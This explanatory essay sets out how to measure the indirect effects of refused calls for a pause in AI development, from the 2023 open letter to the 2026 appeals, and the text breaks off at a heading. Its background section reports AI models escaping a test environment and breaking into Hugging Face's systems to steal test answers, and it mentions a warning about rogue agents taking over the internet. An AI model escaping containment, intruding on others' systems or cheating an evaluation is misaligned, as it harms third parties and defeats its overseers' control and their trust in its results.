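# Measuring the indirect effects of failed calls for a pause in AI development

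## The calls for an AI pause and what happened to them

A moratorium, or pause, is a temporary stop to a defined kind of work. It may be voluntary or required by a government, and it may end on a fixed date or when some condition is met. Since March 2023, scientists, campaign groups and politicians have several times asked companies or governments to pause development of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). No company or government has adopted a pause in the form requested.

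A refused call for a pause can still have indirect effects. It may draw public and official attention to the risks of AI, lead a company or legislature to take some smaller measure, or provoke opposition that sets the callers back. To measure these effects, a researcher has to compare what happened with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if nobody had made the call. That comparison depends on knowing who asked whom for what, when they asked, and how the addressees responded.

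Most of the calls concern the training of AI models, the stage at which software uses large amounts of data to adjust a model's internal numbers until the model performs well. A frontier model is one at or near the most capable level of its time, so the frontier moves as models improve. In March 2023 it was at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released, and by 2026 many models had passed that level. A limit set at GPT-4 and a limit set at the frontier would have covered nearly the same work in 2023 but would cover very different work now.

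### Requests for a stop

The earliest and best-known call is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to found. The letter is dated 22 March 2023, and newspapers reported it on 29 March. It called on "all AI labs to immediately pause for at least 6 months" any training of "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4". The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". If the companies could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Laboratories could continue other AI research, including improving existing systems, and were to spend the six months writing shared safety rules for outside experts to audit.

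The same letter also includes requests to policymakers that get less attention: new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI-made content, an auditing system, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research. Legislators could have granted any of these while training continued. This matters for measurement because a government that passed an auditing law would have given the signatories part of what they wanted without a pause.

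The letter's central request was hard to apply. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out that the letter did not define a model's "power" or provide a method of verification. Two days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) restated the request as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4". Size is easier to check than power, but outsiders could not have used that test either because OpenAI had kept GPT-4's size secret.

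More than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March. They included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The institute's count later reached 31,810. Anyone could add a name through a form on the website, so the total is a poor guide to what experts thought.

None of the large laboratories agreed to the pause. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Kahn's report appeared. A spokesperson for Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI researchers, said the debate over approaches to safety was helpful but made no commitment. The computer scientist Andrew Ng objected that nobody could realistically implement the pause without government enforcement, which governments showed little sign of providing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that on the day the letter made the news, the United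 Kingdom published its own approach to AI and promised to avoid "heavy-handed legislation", while European Union lawmakers were already negotiating a broad AI law. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was describing its existing plans, and he faulted the letter for missing technical nuance. The six months ended in September 2023 without a moratorium anywhere.

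The institute's next call, the Statement on Superintelligence of 22 October 2025, is a single sentence with no addressee, deadline or means of enforcement. It demands "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until the public strongly supports building it and scientists broadly agree that developers will do so safely and keep it under control. The institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

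The signatories did not agree on what they had signed. One wrote in Asia Times that the statement called for a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in a comment that Hardin reproduces, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The prohibition would end once the two conditions held, so it fits the definition of a moratorium without an end date. It also differs from the 2023 letter in practice, because superintelligence did not exist in October 2025. A company could therefore train its next model and claim to be respecting the prohibition, unless some authority ruled on which models came too close to superintelligence.

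More than 800 people had signed at the launch, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI*. The Future of Life Institute reported almost 65,000 signatures by the end of that month, and its website showed 134,015 by August 2026. The signatories were more politically diverse than those in 2023. They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, several Nobel laureates, Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. No government has enacted the prohibition.

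Calls for a pause became more frequent in the summer of 2026, most of them prompted by an incident at OpenAI. In July the company disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. On 10 August the US senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Sanders (2026) quoted all three companies' published promises to stop or pause if a model became too dangerous for their safeguards, and told them, "Pause AI development." He wrote that the Senate would act if they did nothing.

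He repeated the demand in a Fox News article on 1 September. The Rundown AI's *Sanders takes his global AI pause proposal to Fox News* noted that he had given no threshold for a "more powerful" model, no duration and no criteria for restarting. Two days later Sanders (2026), in *Pause AI Development NOW*, asked for "an immediate PAUSE on advanced AI development" and "a permanent BAN on superintelligence". The same day, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* announced that, under the bill he was planning with Representative Greg Casar, the pause would last until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. Only the pause is a moratorium, since the ban on superintelligence has no condition for lifting it. The ban is therefore a stronger demand than the sentence of October 2025.

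Sanders had no list of signatories. On 23 August, Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported that likely Democratic presidential candidates were avoiding the question. The article also recalls that when Sanders became the first member of Congress to back a moratorium on new data centres, in late 2025, most Democrats who gave an opinion rejected it, yet by August 2026 candidates of both parties were proposing state-level pauses. Axios offers this as a sign that he shapes debate. That may be right, but local anger about data centres was growing in the same months, and the order of events alone cannot separate his influence from that anger. Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* reported that in early December he was still asking Congress for both the pause and the ban.

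The broadest request came on 29 September 2026 from a group of civil society organisations working on digital rights, labour, racial and gender justice, the environment and related causes. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reprints the text. The group wants governments to impose an immediate global moratorium on developing, financing and selling frontier AI, companies to stop such work at once, and investors to pause their funding. It defines frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models with "the potential to cause severe or widespread harm to humans", which could include models well behind the most capable ones.

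The moratorium could end only after five conditions were met: independent assessors certify models before release; companies disclose safety spending and serious incidents; companies carry out human rights and environmental checks, backed by civil and criminal liability; governments prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control; and strict controls apply in sectors such as health and finance. Meeting all five would take years of lawmaking in many countries, so in practice the request is for a long stop. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* reports more than 60 signatories. By early December no government had imposed the moratorium.

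### Appeals for a slower pace

Two prominent appeals in 2026 came from inside the industry. The press often grouped them with the calls for a pause, but they were appeals for what people then called pacing, which meant deliberately slowing frontier development without halting it.

In June, an Anthropic co-founder argued that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier AI work. Semafor reported this support for having the option as a call for a slowdown, under the headline *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*. On 28 July, employees of the leading laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to back an international effort to build the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI research done by AI systems. They argued that competition puts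 each company and country under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world has no technical or legal means of slowing everyone together.

More than 1,200 employees had signed within a day or so, and the total later reached 1,386. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. These people decide what the companies train, which few of the 2023 signatories did. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stressed that the employees were not asking any company to slow down at that moment. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told her that "they don't want a pause". In his August letter, Sanders nonetheless described their request as one for "a pause button".

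Amodei went further in an essay on 12 September, writing that the industry "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" and warning that in six to twelve months a swarm of rogue AI agents might be able to take over the internet. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei asked other companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, promised that Anthropic would do so regardless, and urged democratic countries to agree on safety standards and seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Altman and Musk agreed with him the same day, and Altman promised evaluators similar access at OpenAI. It is hard to check whether companies have slowed down as Amodei asked, because he set no rate of progress that would count as slow enough and expected that progress would "still seem fast".

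| Appeal | Request | Addressee | Signatories | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, March 2023 | No training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | All AI labs; governments as a fallback | 1,100+ in the first week, later 31,810 | Failed; the six months ended in September 2023 |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Prohibition until scientific consensus and public buy-in | None named | 800+ at launch; 134,015 by August 2026 | No government has adopted it |
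| Sanders, August and September 2026 | Pause on advanced AI; from September also a permanent ban on superintelligence | Three chief executives, then Congress | One senator | Companies and Congress have adopted neither |
| Civil society statement, September 2026 | Global moratorium until five conditions hold | Governments, companies, investors | 60+ organisations and experts | No government has imposed it |
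| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Tools for slowing development | US government | 1,386 employees | Not a request for a moratorium |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Slower progress and outside evaluators | AI companies; governments | One chief executive | Not a request for a moratorium; Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators access |

### Which calls failed, and which is old enough to judge

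A failed call is a public request for a moratorium that its addressees did not adopt in the form and time asked. This definition is deliberately strict. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that on 22 September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. This may be an indirect effect of earlier calls for a pause, if someone can show the link, but those calls still count as failed because testing is not a pause. A lull that a company had already planned would not make a call successful either. Altman's remark about GPT-5 would not have satisfied the 2023 letter even if every other laboratory had also been idle, because the signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause.

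The employees' statement and Amodei's essay fall outside the rule because neither requested a moratorium. The Statement on Superintelligence is harder to classify because it set no deadline. It can only count as failed as of a given date, and as of early December 2026 it does. Sanders and the civil society group asked for an immediate stop and did not get one, though Congress or another government could still grant a later version.

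The other limit on what anyone can conclude is that most of the calls are recent. Attention can jump within days, but laws and company rules take much longer to write, and it takes longer still to see whether they last. Only the 2023 letter, which came out more than three and a half years ago, is old enough for anyone to judge its longer-term effects. The Statement on Superintelligence is a little over thirteen months old, Sanders's September call is three months old, and the civil society call is less than ten weeks old.

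Even with more time, researchers will also struggle to attribute any change in opinion or policy in autumn 2026 to a single call or event. The employees' statement, Sanders's letter and article, the announcement of his bill, Amodei's essay, the 21-country statement and the civil society call all appeared between 28 July and 29 September. Another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned a few days before Amodei's essay. The Hugging Face break-in preceded all of them and would have alarmed people without any petition. The calls also drew on one another. Sanders cited the employees, and the civil society group opened its case with the developers' admission that they needed to slow down. Amodei received Sanders's demand in August and published his own appeal in September, but he had already signed the employees' statement in July.

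The 2023 letter was more isolated, since no other call for a moratorium came soon after it, but it overlapped with other AI developments. GPT-4 had been released about a week before the letter's date, and European lawmakers had begun their negotiations before anyone signed it.

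## What should count as success when the request is refused

No public call for an AI moratorium has produced one. By that standard, a letter nobody read and a letter that led a government to pass some other law both count as failures, so researchers need finer measures to tell them apart. Sociologists, political scientists and legal scholars have proposed several, mostly after studying labour unions, civil rights groups and others who had to fight for a hearing. These measures need some adjustment to fit the 2023 letter because its signatories included chief executives and famous scientists.

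### What a losing campaign can win

In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the sociologist William Gamson studied 53 American groups that challenged established powers between 1800 and 1945. As Giugni recounts in *The outcomes of social movements* (1994), Gamson asked whether each group's opponents had come to accept it as a legitimate representative, and whether the people it spoke for had gained new advantages during the campaign or its aftermath. The answers give four possible outcomes. A full response meant that a group won both acceptance and advantages, and collapse meant that it won neither. Preemption meant that opponents granted advantages without accepting the group. Co-optation meant that they accepted the group, for example by giving its leaders seats on a committee, but granted no new advantages.

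Both of the mixed outcomes could follow a call to pause AI. A government co-opts campaigners if it invites them to a summit and then leaves the companies alone. It preempts them if it passes an auditing law of the kind the 2023 signatories wanted without consulting them. New advantages are harder to identify here than they were for Gamson's groups, many of which were unions. A union that wins can point to higher wages, whereas a pause would benefit the public at large, perhaps by preventing an accident.

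Jack Goldstone reanalysed Gamson's data and concluded that national crises affected whether groups succeeded, while their organisation and tactics made no difference. Morris Zelditch objected that one group's success may depend on the fate of others in the sample. Both points apply to the 2026 calls, which followed an alarming break-in and cited one another.

Gamson's scheme also skips the steps between a demand and a change in people's lives. The political scientist Paul Schumaker separated five of them in 1975, and Paul Burstein, Rachel Einwohner and Jocelyn Hollander added one more in their chapter of *The Politics of Social Protest* (1995), edited by Jenkins and Klandermans. The result works as a ladder of official response:

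- Access: officials listen, for instance by letting campaigners testify at a hearing.
- Agenda: a legislator introduces the bill the campaigners want.
- Policy: the legislature adopts it.
- Output: agencies enforce it as the campaigners intended.
- Impact: it has the consequences they hoped for.
- Structural change: the rules of politics themselves shift and give campaigners more influence later on. The end of literacy tests for American voters is an example, because it helped less-educated white citizens as well as Black ones.

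Burstein and colleagues think it plausible that each step up to impact takes more resources than the one before, and they use the ladder to separate real change from symbolic victories, such as a law that nobody enforces. They report that most researchers had studied only whether a law passed. Few had looked at access, and very few at agendas, enforcement or consequences. Carol Mueller, who did study the lower steps, found that the American riots of the 1960s won symbolic reassurance from officials more often than actual change. An open letter could likewise lead to hearings but no laws.

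The ladder needs two adjustments for AI. Burstein and colleagues define a social movement by its use of disruptive tactics, such as sit-ins and boycotts, at least part of the time. They do not count letter-writing campaigns as disruptive, so an open letter falls outside the cases they reviewed. The ladder still helps because it classifies what officials do, not what campaigners do. However, the ladder covers only governments, while the 2023 signatories addressed companies first. The steps apply easily enough to companies, which can meet the callers, take their demand to the board, publish a rule, and keep to the rule when doing so becomes expensive.

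Campaigns often get an issue onto the agenda without getting a policy adopted. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) treats the two steps as separate puzzles. The usual explanation for the gap is the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 theory, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise. Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams: the problems that officials recognise, the solutions that specialists have worked out, and politics, which includes elections and the national mood. Occasionally a policy window opens, which is a short period when somebody can join the three. According to Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a window may open with a new problem, a change of government or a change of mood. It closes when the crisis passes, a key person leaves, no single alternative emerges, or the problem seems to have been fixed.

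A refused call could affect any of Kingdon's three streams by persuading officials that a problem exists, giving them a worked-out proposal, or changing the public mood. His theory also complicates the ladder, because a small concession can close the policy window. In July 2023 the White House secured voluntary safety commitments from AI companies. This looks like a modest gain for the signatories, but it was a setback if officials then concluded that they had dealt with the matter. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director and organiser of the letter, dismissed the commitments as "not nearly up to the task" in Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023). A researcher can check whether they were a setback by looking for officials who later gave them as a reason not to legislate.

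Legal scholars have gone further and asked whether defeat itself can be useful. NeJaime's *Winning Through Losing* (2011) describes how US gay rights advocates responded when the Supreme Court upheld Georgia's sodomy law in Bowers v. Hardwick in 1986. They used the ruling to stir up anger among supporters, raise money and found new groups, including at least 21 state organisations. The loss also pushed them towards state governments and state courts, which were friendlier to their cause. Eleven states decriminalised sodomy after Bowers, eight of them through the courts, and in 2003 the Supreme Court overruled Bowers in Lawrence v. Texas.

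State repeals of sodomy laws after *Bowers* do not show that the ruling helped, because states had been repealing these laws before 1986 and more might have done so without it. NeJaime wrote that scholars still had to work out the conditions under which losing helps. One condition seems to be that somebody else can still grant the request, as state legislatures and courts could after *Bowers*. By 2011, voters in many states had written bans on same-sex marriage into their constitutions, which closed that route to couples who might lose in federal court. *The Upside of Losing*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, concerns litigants who sue knowing that they may lose, because a defeat can show vividly what the existing law does to people.

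A refused open letter gives campaigners less to work with than a lost lawsuit, because a court announces its decision on a known day and gives reasons, while the large AI companies mostly carried on without a formal answer. The Future of Life Institute did have a date to use, since the pause it requested was for six months. As that period ended, it published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), which asked governments to register large computing resources, audit powerful systems and license their release. The Institute had turned from the companies to governments, much as the gay rights advocates had turned to the states.

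### What the organisers and signatories said they wanted

In its letter, the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause, shared safety rules and government measures, including well-funded institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. In its FAQ of 31 March 2023, the institute wrote that its "central hope" was for the competing companies to pause and coordinate on safety. It expected the government measures to take longer than six months and thought the letter could help "channel the political will" for them. As an early example, it cited UNESCO, which had used the letter to press its member states to act faster on UNESCO's AI ethics principles.

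By September the emphasis had changed. In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said his "key goal" had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, and that he was "never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause". Jaan Tallinn said in the institute's six-month statement that he had supported the letter to make experts' growing fears known. Musk had already said in June that he only wanted to state his view "for the record", as quoted in *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023). Aguirre told Axios that he now saw the coming British summit on AI safety as the best hope for slowing development, and Axios called this a "subtle reframing" of the six-month pause.

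Signatories had expressed similar views much earlier. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories, mostly experts. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people, nearly all in late April and early May 2023. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed. Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and Moshe Vardi disagreed with almost every line, but both signed anyway. The signatories wanted to reach companies, regulators and the public. Peter Reiner thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield wanted regulators to act. Joe Kwon said he would be happy with side effects, such as public attention and proposed regulations, "even if the moratorium failed".

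These interviews are the best evidence of what the signatories wanted, but only about a quarter of those contacted replied, and those who did may have thought more about their reasons than the others had. Press coverage had also surged weeks earlier, so the interviewees already knew the letter had attracted attention when they explained why they had signed.

The signatories also wanted attention for different risks. James Koppel worried most about human extinction and said that convincing even one person to take AI risks more seriously was worth a lot. Vardi and many others were concerned with the "clear and present danger" of AI already in use, including misinformation, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. If the letter made people think more about extinction and less about misinformation, it helped Koppel's aim but may have hurt Vardi's.

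Some signatories later called the letter a success. Olle Häggström, a Swedish professor of mathematical statistics, said in Analytics India Magazine's *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure* that the letter had put safety and risk "on the public agenda". He said the pause was "just something that we put on the table for concreteness", to get a discussion going. Dan Hendrycks, whose research the letter cited, drew a different lesson from the refusal. He argued that companies will not stop voluntarily while their competitors continue, so somebody should build a "pause button" for use if things become more dangerous.

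The Future of Life Institute's own reviews were more mixed. After six months, it credited the letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk. It also listed later events, including a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, congressional hearings and White House meetings, but did not explain how the letter had contributed to any of them. In the same statement, the psychologist Gary Marcus complained of "a lot of talk" and no new laws. After a year, Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, listed President Biden's executive order on AI, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the British summit, and the European Parliament's vote for the AI law. He also conceded that the companies, "if anything", had sped up, which was the opposite of the letter's main request.

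### Can success defined afterwards fail?

An obvious objection to the shift from the "central hope" of March to the "key goal" of September is that the organisers would have counted a pause as a victory, but counted the debate as one when the companies refused. On some accounts, nothing could have counted as failure. Musk achieved his aim by signing, and Häggström told Analytics India Magazine that the interview itself was a sign of the letter's success. By that test, any enquiry about the letter would count in its favour.

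One option is to take a campaign's aims from documents written before anyone knew the outcome. Burstein and colleagues define a campaign's goals as those it formally states to outsiders, in speech or in writing, and ignore what individual members privately want or what observers think the campaign is for. Formal goals leave a dated record, and they are usually what the other side responds to.

This rule gives clear answers for two kinds of outcome from the 2023 letter. The signatories asked for a pause before the companies refused it, so the pause failed. They also asked for auditing, liability and new regulators before most governments had acted, so a researcher can score those measures without relying on later accounts. The rule is less clear about public attention. Newspapers covered the letter on 29 March, the FAQ came out two days later, and the interviews took place in April and May.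 Only the letter came before the outcome, and it did not ask for public attention.

Organisers have a good reason to leave such a goal out of a letter. Companies could easily ignore one that told them "we do not expect you to do this", so Tegmark may be describing his thinking in March accurately. It is also possible to hope for a pause without expecting one. According to Struckman and Kupiec, the institute contacted hundreds of researchers and collected their signatures weeks before publication. The emails it sent them might settle the question. If they described the aim as starting a debate, then attention was a goal from the beginning. Without such evidence, a rise in attention is better described as an effect of the letter, if the letter caused it, than as the success its organisers had planned.

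Dated documents have other weaknesses. The institute said it would keep updating the FAQ, so a researcher needs an archived copy from March 2023. The requests are also vague about quantity. The signatories wanted a "robust" system of auditing, and people could disagree about whether a particular law provides one. Researchers have to set the threshold themselves, and anyone who sets it now for the 2023 letter already knows what happened. For the calls of autumn 2026, researchers can still write down thresholds before the outcomes are known, as medical researchers do when they register a trial's main measure before treating any patients.

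A list of outcomes drawn only from the callers' stated goals would miss any harm the call does, since nobody lists harm among their aims. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection AI, told Axios that the letter calling for a pause had damaged its authors' credibility with the developers whose cooperation they needed. Hoffman had a stake in the industry the letter criticised, but the harm he described is a real possibility.

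### Attention as an end or a means

The case for counting attention as a success rests on the letter's statement that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Michael Osborne, an Oxford professor of machine learning who signed it, told Analytics India Magazine that AI must be "subject to democratic governance". On this view, public debate is part of the goal, because citizens cannot govern a technology they never discuss.

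The letter's central principle was that developers should build powerful systems only when they are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable. Debate that leaves development unchanged does nothing to meet that condition. Even if the goal is democratic control, people have to decide something, and a government that holds hearings and then leaves matters to the companies has still delegated the decision.

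Attention could still matter as a first step towards laws, but there is reason to doubt that it often leads to them. *The Impact of Public Opinion and Advocacy on Public Policy* (2024), a review of articles published between 2000 and 2020 in 68 political science and sociology journals, found that in most cases neither public opinion nor advocacy had influenced policy. The review leaves open whether that finding is plausible. It also barely addresses whether attention matters for new issues that officials have hardly considered, where Kingdon's theory would give it the most weight.

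Attention is worth recording as an intermediate result. It may be necessary, because officials rarely legislate on a problem they have not noticed, but a surge in coverage should not be counted as a substitute for a law. Attention can also work against the people calling for a pause. Axios noted that some critics thought the 2023 signatories were exaggerating what AI could do. Coverage that spread the exaggeration could have helped AI companies attract customers and investors.

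### Outcomes to score

A fair score must be able to count against the call for a pause as well as for it, so each outcome below has an observable sign of success and one of failure. These signs establish only that something changed. Showing that the call caused the change requires separate tests.

The time limits are a matter of judgement. The Future of Life Institute wrote that governments would need more than six months, and a bill in the United States lapses if it does not pass within a two-year Congress. In Europe, the Commission proposed the AI law in April 2021 and Parliament passed it in March 2024, which suggests allowing about three years for a major law and longer for enforcement. The Statement on Superintelligence sets no deadline, so without a time limit its supporters could claim every later AI law as a success.

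| Outcome | Sign of a gain | Sign of a loss | Time limit after the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public attention | Coverage and polls show more concern about AI risk than the earlier trend predicts | Concern falls, or coverage dwells on the callers' motives | 3 months for a jump, 12 to see whether it lasts |
| Acceptance | Officials or companies consult the callers | Officials or companies cite the call as a reason to ignore them | 12 months |
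| Official agenda | A legislator introduces a measure from the call | Legislators shelve a similar measure already under discussion | 24 months |
| Policy | A government adopts a measure from the call | A government bans such measures, or cites voluntary promises as a reason not to act | 36 months |
| Output and impact | Regulators enforce the measure and companies change how they train or release models | Regulators leave it unenforced, or companies move the work elsewhere | 60 months |
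| Structural change | A permanent body gives outsiders a say over frontier AI | A government abolishes such a body or limits its powers | 60 months |
| Company conduct | A company publishes a rule for when it will stop, and keeps it | A company speeds up, or weakens a rule it already had | 12 months to publish, 36 to see whether it holds |
| Campaign strength | New groups, members and donors appear, and callers find new addressees | Signatories withdraw, or moderate groups lose support (a radical flank effect) | 24 months |

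Some late effects will fall outside these limits. Campaigners sometimes prepare a proposal years before a policy window opens, and the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face may have opened one for ideas that date from 2023. A researcher can make an exception when documents show that officials took a measure from the earlier call, but not merely because the measure resembles it.

The 36-month limit for the 2023 letter passed in March 2026, so only enforcement, impact and structural change can still count, until March 2028. The Statement on Superintelligence reached its 12-month limit in October 2026. For the civil society call of 29 September 2026, even the three-month limit on a jump in attention has not passed.

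## How to tell an effect from a coincidence

Any outcome that a researcher might attribute to the 2023 letter could have changed anyway. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the letter, so a researcher has to estimate it. One way is to extend an earlier trend past the date of the letter. Another is to search the records for the steps that would have linked the letter to its supposed effect. The most convincing way is to find a similar group that the event never reached, but no such group exists for the letter.

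### Eleven weeks in 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. According to Semafor's *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that ‘surpasses ChatGPT’*, Google announced AI plans the same day, and Microsoft had an announcement due that Thursday. People who began to worry about AI that month may have been reacting to the products rather than to the pause letter.

The letter is dated 22 March, a week before the first press reports. A broken embargo may explain the gap. In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute admitted that people had shared the letter on social media too early.

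Getting the start date wrong by a week can distort a before-and-after study. Suppose newspapers ran 10 articles a day on AI risk until 28 March and 40 a day for the next two weeks. A researcher who starts counting on 22 March will find an average of 30 a day over the three weeks, and so will report an increase of 20 a day when the real one was 30. Monthly figures are worse, because March includes more than two weeks of GPT-4 but only three days of publicity for the letter, and Italy's ban on ChatGPT covers most of April. Studies of the Statement on Superintelligence could make the same dating mistake, because the Future of Life Institute's website dates it 22 September 2025, a month before the launch.

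| Date in 2023 | Event | Problem for a study of the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | Attention to AI jumps before the letter |
| 20 March | OpenAI takes ChatGPT offline after a fault exposes users' data | Regulators gain their own reason to act |
| 22 March | Date printed on the letter | Few people have seen it |
| 29 March | Newspapers report the letter; the UK publishes its AI policy | The policy looks like a response but cannot be one |
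| 30–31 March | Italy's privacy regulator issues an order against OpenAI, which withdraws ChatGPT there | The ban looks like the pause that the signatories wanted |
| 11–24 April | France, Spain and Germany announce investigations of ChatGPT | They may have followed Italy, not the letter |
| 28 April | ChatGPT returns to Italy | Coverage of AI regulation rises again |
| 30 May | AI executives and scientists sign a statement on extinction | The letter may have helped to bring it about |

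The May statement is the hardest of these events to classify. Its single sentence, given in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and does not mention a pause. Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both signed it. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that many of the signatories had not signed the March letter.

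The March letter may have made it easier for executives to speak about extinction in public, or given them a reason to support something milder. If so, treating the May statement as an unrelated event and subtracting its influence would also remove part of the letter's effect. But if the Center for AI Safety would have published the statement anyway, leaving its influence in would overstate the letter's effect. Doing the analysis both ways gives a range. Narrowing it would require the organisers' correspondence from that spring.

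### Comparing a series with its own past

An interrupted time series compares a series after an event with the continuation of its earlier trend. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) explains the method with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. The data cover 59 months of hospital admissions for heart attacks and similar emergencies, with 600 to 1,100 admissions a month. After the ban, admissions were about 11% below what the earlier trend predicted.

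The standard model is

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Xₜ + β₃(t − T₀)Xₜ

where Yₜ is the outcome in month t, and Xₜ is 0 before the event and 1 from month T₀, when the event happens. β₀ is the starting level and β₁ is the trend, the amount by which the outcome was already changing each month. β₂ is the level change, a jump at the moment of the event. β₃ is the slope change, the amount by which the monthly trend speeds up or slows down afterwards. Setting Xₜ to 0 in the later months gives the counterfactual.

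In an invented example, members of a parliament make 2, 3, 4 and 5 speeches about AI risk in four successive months. Campaigners then publish a letter, and members make 7, 8, 9 and 10 speeches in the next four months.

| Month | Speeches | Earlier trend, continued | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 (letter) | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 6 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
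| 7 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 8 | 10 | 9 | 1 |

Speeches were already rising by one a month and would have reached 6, 7, 8 and 9 without the letter, so the trend-adjusted effect is 1 extra speech a month. Comparing the monthly averages, 3.5 before the letter and 8.5 after, gives 5 because it ignores the trend. In the model, β₀, β₁ and β₂ all equal 1, and β₃ equals 0 because the members' speeches kept rising at the old rate.

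If the later counts had been 7, 9, 11 and 13, the level change would still be 1 and the slope change would also be 1. Here, β₂ equals the level change only if the formula uses (t − T₀). The 2016 tutorial used t instead, an error that Lopez Bernal and colleagues' *Corrigendum* (2020) corrected. With t, the same counts give β₂ = −4, which a careless reader would report as a drop of 4 speeches when there was a jump of 1.

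The answer of 1 depends entirely on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. Four months is a very short time to judge a trend from, and interest in AI was hardly growing in a straight line in early 2023. The model also can't identify what caused the jump. If a company had released an alarming new product in month 5, the table would look the same. Lopez Bernal and colleagues name simultaneous events as one of the main threats to the method. *Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design* is more critical. It checked the method against the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment, in which the state allocated coverage by lottery, and concluded that a single series is much more vulnerable to this problem than researchers often admit, and can mislead them.

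Daily data would help a little with the 2023 letter. A researcher could estimate separate jumps for GPT-4 on 14 March and the letter on 29 March. But that leaves only fifteen days to measure how fast excitement about GPT-4 was fading, so the estimate for the letter would depend heavily on the rate of fading the researcher assumed. Since Italy's order came the day after the letter made the news, their effects are almost impossible to separate.

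A stronger remedy is a control series, one that the event should not have affected. Newspaper articles about ChatGPT as a product might serve, because GPT-4 would have increased both those articles and the articles about risk. But the letter named GPT-4, so it probably increased coverage of the product too. A researcher could instead count only articles that mention an AI "pause". Those were rare before the letter, so the letter would almost certainly have caused any jump in them, but the jump would show only that newspapers reported the letter.

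Lopez Bernal and colleagues also advise researchers to decide before looking at the data whether they expect a jump, a change of slope or a delayed effect. Someone who tries every version and keeps the best fit is likely to find an effect in random noise.

### Following the documents

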